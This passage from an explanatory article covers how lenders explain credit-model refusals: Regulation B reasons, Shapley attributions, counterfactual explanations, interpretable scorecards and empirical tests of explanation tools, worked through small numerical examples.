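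Finally, the attribution explains the model's score, which may not be what decided the case. If an applicant scores high enough for approval but the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must give the bankruptcy as the reason. An attribution would instead list the features that kept the score from being higher. If the score is neither high enough to approve nor low enough to refuse, and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's assessment.

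A similar problem arises when one of the features is a credit bureau score, because the attribution doesn't show what produced that score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors behind it. These factors explain the bureau's score, so under the commentary they can't replace the lender's own reasons.

### The main reason may not be enough

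In the earlier credit score, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, a is 1 for a steady income and b is 1 for a clean repayment record. The lender approves applicants who score at least 20. An applicant with neither, at (0, 0), scores 10. Only applicants with both pass, with a score of 22, so they are the natural reference.

The applicant is 12 points short of the reference. The Shapley values again divide this gap into 7 points for income and 5 for the record, so income is the main reason.

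Suppose she finds a steady job and applies again. Her score is now 14, and the lender refuses her a second time. The table shows the reasons at each stage, using an applicant who has both as the comparison.

| Applicant | Score | Income | Clean record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | −7 | −5 | Refused |
| Steady income only | 14 | 0 | −8 | Refused |
| Clean record only | 12 | −10 | 0 | Refused |
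| Both | 22 | 0 | 0 | Approved |

The first letter was correct that income accounted for the largest share of the gap, but fixing income alone recovers only 4 of its 7 points, because the other 3 also depend on having a clean record. In the second letter, the shortfall from her record has grown from 5 to 8 points, although her record hasn't changed.

Regulation B would almost certainly require the letter to list both reasons here, but she still couldn't tell from the list that she needs both changes. The lender could add one sentence: "You would have been approved with both a steady income and a clean repayment record, but not with only one of them." The lender needs only the four scores in the table to write this.

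### Counterfactual explanations

That sentence is a counterfactual explanation. To find one, software searches for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ pass mark

where x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed data and d measures the size of the change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for the GDPR in 2017. They argued that a lender could use them to tell people what would have to be different without revealing how the model works. The Court's remark in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports this approach, and a lender can check every statement of this kind by running the model once.

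A decision often has more than one counterfactual. The applicant with 230 points and a pass mark of 260 could have passed with an income of 37.5 instead of 30, or with two missed payments instead of three. Either change adds the missing 30 points. To call one of them smaller, the lender has to decide how many euros of income equal one missed payment, and the data can't determine that. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned in 2020 that such choices give the lender considerable power over what applicants learn and what they try to change.

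A change that would reverse the decision may also be impossible to make or have side effects. She can't undo a missed payment, though it may eventually drop off her record. She could raise her income by changing jobs, but suppose the model also adds 5 points for each year in the current job and she has been in hers for four years. She would gain 30 points for income and lose 20 for job tenure, leaving her 20 points below the pass mark. A counterfactual that changes one column and holds the rest fixed would leave out the lost tenure points. The lender could also retrain the model or raise the pass mark before she applies again, so the letter should make clear that it describes the past decision and doesn't promise a future loan.

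Under US law, a counterfactual probably can't replace the principal reasons. If the pass mark were 280, a search that tried only average values for income and missed payments would return only missed payments. A comparison with all applicants would still show a shortfall of 40 points for income, so leaving income out could omit a principal reason. Giving both kinds of information takes little extra work and answers both questions.

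### Models simple enough to read

A lender could instead use a model that people can read. The two-feature credit score fits in a table with four rows, and anyone with the table can work out the reasons for a refusal and every possible remedy. In a widely cited 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argued for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones, because an explanation that always agreed with the opaque model would make that model unnecessary. The credit scoring company FICO published data on home equity loans for a competition in 2018, and Rudin's team used the data to build a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives.

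One dataset can't show that this is always possible. If a complex model is better at identifying good borrowers, replacing it means refusing some people who would have repaid. Across 100,000 applications, a difference in accuracy of half a percentage point amounts to 500 decisions. A lender should therefore measure the difference on its own data before assuming that it's negligible or that it justifies an opaque model.

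Readable models also have limits. An applicant may find a scorecard with 40 correlated columns as hard to follow as a SHAP chart. Someone still has to choose the principal reasons, and even the linear score, whose formula fits on one line, gave one or two reasons depending on the reference group. Publishing the formula could also help applicants manipulate their data, for instance by moving money between accounts shortly before they apply.

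The biggest advantage of a readable model is that its reasons don't depend on a separate method that might misrepresent the model. This makes it a sensible first choice for a loan decision with a modest number of meaningful columns. A more complex model is justified only if the measured gain in accuracy is worth the extra checking.

### How accurate and consistent are the reasons?

The best-known test in this area comes from FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and a Stanford group that included Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. In work published in 2022 and extended in 2023, they evaluated explanation tools from seven companies, as well as open-source methods, on consumer lending models. They examined whether the tools identified features that drove the predictions for refused applicants, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results could help applicants improve their chances.

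Some tools identified the important features reliably, even for complex models, but no tool was best for every purpose, and the results depended on how people used the tools. This is good evidence against the claim that lenders can't give accurate reasons for a machine-learning model's decisions. But a lender using SHAP can still give inaccurate reasons if it chooses an unsuitable reference group or words the reasons badly.

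A list of accurate reasons can also leave out much of the explanation. Suppose a model has hundreds of features and an applicant scores 100 points below the reference. A letter that lists the four largest shortfalls, of 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, covers only 30 of the 100 points, so fixing all four might still leave the applicant far from approval. The fifth feature could have a shortfall of 5.9 points, in which case a tiny change in the model could move it onto the list.

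More recent evidence on consistency is less reassuring. In the lending simulation by Caraker and colleagues, retraining the model changed the main reason for many refused applicants. Some of these changes might disappear if the refusal letter named only "income" instead of one of the simulation's five related kinds of income. But a lender that scores only one kind would then be giving a less specific reason.

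Lenders can test whether the reasons in their refusal letters are accurate and useful. They could take 500 refused applications, set the named factors to their reference values and run the model again, then repeat the test with the same number of unnamed factors as a control. Suppose changing the named factors raises the score in 490 cases, and by much more than the control does, but reverses the decision in only 150. The reasons would then be accurate for most applicants, but for 350 of the 500, changing the named factors would not be enough to get the application approved.
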